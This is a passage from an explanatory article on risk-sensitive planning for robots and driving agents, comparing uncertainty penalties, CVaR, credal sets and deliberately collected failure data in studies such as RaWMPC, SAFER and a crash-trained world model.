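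The equation separates the two kinds of uncertainty correctly, but it can't add uncertainty that is missing from the belief. In the last row, a penalty of any size leaves the crossing at its full value of 12. In the third row, one standard deviation is only 1.4 points, because variance is a poor indicator of a small chance of a large loss. Luis and colleagues report better performance with the equation than with other uncertainty estimates in online and offline tests, but those results don't show that it protects against hazards missing from the data.

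A penalty for uncertainty can even steer a robot towards danger. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested a simulated robot that navigates among eight fixed and four moving obstacles using 32 distance readings. The model and planner stayed the same, and only the risk penalty changed:

| Weight of the penalty | Ensemble disagreement | Predictor trained on past collisions | Smallest predicted distance to an obstacle |
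|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 1% |

The figures are collision rates over 200 episodes. Disagreement correlated only weakly with collisions, at about 0.1. Wang explains that penalising it led the robot to places where its next position was easy to predict, which in narrow corridors could be close to obstacles. The rise from 26% to 34% may partly be chance, since the difference between two independent groups of this size has a standard error of almost 5 points, but the advantage of the collision predictor is much clearer.

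Wang limits the conclusion to tasks in which the robot can't observe everything and a collision changes the outcome abruptly. In smoother, fully observable tasks, penalties on model uncertainty work better. The successful predictor also needed recorded collisions, which a crash-free dataset lacks.

### Separate settings for luck and ignorance

1R2R uses one α for uncertainty about both outcomes and models, so Rigter and colleagues suggested composite risk measures to treat the two separately. The rule of Löhr and colleagues does this, with α for outcomes and c for models. At c = 1, only the best-fitting model remains, and the agent maximises ordinary CVaR. At α = 1, it maximises the mean return under the worst plausible model. When both are 1, it maximises the mean return under the best-fitting model, as an ordinary planner does.

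The driving task needs both settings, because caution about models matters most when data are scarce and caution about outcomes remains necessary when they are plentiful. Without the credal set, the agent takes the short road while the data contain no crash. Löhr and colleagues didn't test a driving agent with a credal set and α = 1, but its behaviour with plentiful data can be inferred from the returns. It would know the crash probabilities almost exactly and would prefer a mean return of 20.4 to one of 14.

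The data don't determine how cautious to be. In the image classification tests, letting c approach zero pushed the predictions towards equal probabilities for every class, which avoided extreme errors but made the average error much worse.

### Collecting failures on purpose

More data on the hazard would let the agent avoid real dangers without refusing every unfamiliar road. Sun, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected such data in simulation for RaWMPC, the driving system they present in *Risk-Aware World Model Predictive Control for Generalizable End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. RaWMPC's world model can start from a small set of recorded drives that contain no traffic violations. In these drives, the correct prediction for every type of accident is "no", so the model learns to predict that accidents never happen.

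The model then controls a simulated car. At each stage, it ranks 50 candidate sequences of ten actions by predicted cost. The car follows a random sequence, one of the five with the lowest predicted cost or one of the five with the highest. At first the car follows only random sequences, because a model trained without any crashes can't yet identify dangerous ones. By the end of training, the car follows a high-cost sequence 30% of the time, and the model trains on the results.

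The benchmark has 220 short routes. Its driving score combines progress with penalties for accidents and other violations.

| Sequences used in training | Driving score | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Random, low-cost and high-cost | 88.3 | 70.5% |
| Random and low-cost | 83.9 | 61.7% |
| Random only | 70.4 | 46.8% |

Leaving out the deliberately risky driving reduced the number of successful routes by about 19. Raising the share of recorded safe drives from 10% to 30%, with the same total amount of data, lowered the score from 88.3 to 87.0. RaWMPC weights the predicted probability of each kind of accident by a fixed penalty instead of optimising a tail objective such as CVaR, so the improvement comes from better predictions.

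The trained model detected 99% of collisions with pedestrians, but 48% of its pedestrian warnings were false alarms. It missed 16% of collisions with vehicles. Sun and colleagues consider false alarms preferable to missed hazards, though a false alarm can make the car brake or turn unnecessarily.

Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, object that a system like RaWMPC has to cause its own failures, which would be unacceptable on public roads, and that a crash doesn't teach it what it should have done. In their method, partly trained drivers and scripted disturbances cause the failures in simulation, and an expert program labels every state with the right action and its value. The planner then subtracts a limited penalty for predicted collisions from the return. SAFER had the highest route completion in their comparison, 95%, but it used a bird's-eye view taken directly from the simulator,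 which a car on a real road doesn't have.

Recorded accidents are another source of data on rare hazards. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* trained a model on ordinary drives and 6,194 clips of real crashes. Half a second before impact, the model predicted 86% of the collisions, while two other driving world models, Vista and GEM, missed most of them. On ordinary clips from the same dashcam collection, it predicted a false collision 8% of the time, compared with 2% for the other two.

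The team also drove a research van towards a pedestrian dummy in six trials. After the dummy began to cross, a planner using the new model chose to brake at all 30 decision points, compared with nine when it used Vista. Before the crossing, the planner with the new model chose to brake unnecessarily at three of 30 points. A human drove the van throughout, so the test compared the planner's choices rather than their outcomes.

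The way extra failures are selected affects a planner that uses CVaR. If they come from taking risky actions more often, the model can still learn the right probabilities, because the chance of each outcome for a given action in a given state hasn't changed. But selecting recordings because they ended in a crash distorts those probabilities. If a situation leads to a crash once in 1,000 cases and each crash is 1,000 times as likely to be included in the dataset as each safe ending, the model will learn a crash probability of about 0.5. Unless the developer corrects for this, CVaR will greatly overstate the risk of ordinary driving.

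### Outcomes that nobody listed

The credal agent avoided a crash it had never observed because Löhr and colleagues had listed a crash as a possible outcome of entering any cell and specified its penalty. The agent only had to estimate the probability of a crash from the data. If the list had contained only the next cell on the road, every distribution in the credal set would have given that cell probability 1, whatever the value of c. A Bayesian prior has the same limit, because an outcome missing from the list never gains probability.

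A credal set (a set of candidate probability distributions) for a neural model can also leave out hazards that the data rarely or never show. If the set contains only normal distributions over a robot's position, widening it allows more varied predicted positions but doesn't add a fall as a separate event.

The way a model groups situations can also hide a hazard. For images, Löhr and colleagues measure the amount of evidence by the number of similar training examples, and they list the quality of this comparison as a limitation. If a network can't tell thin ice from thick ice, 1,000 safe crossings of thick ice will also count as evidence that thin ice is safe.

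Simulated failures depend on someone's list too. RaWMPC can learn only about the kinds of accident that its simulator includes and labels.
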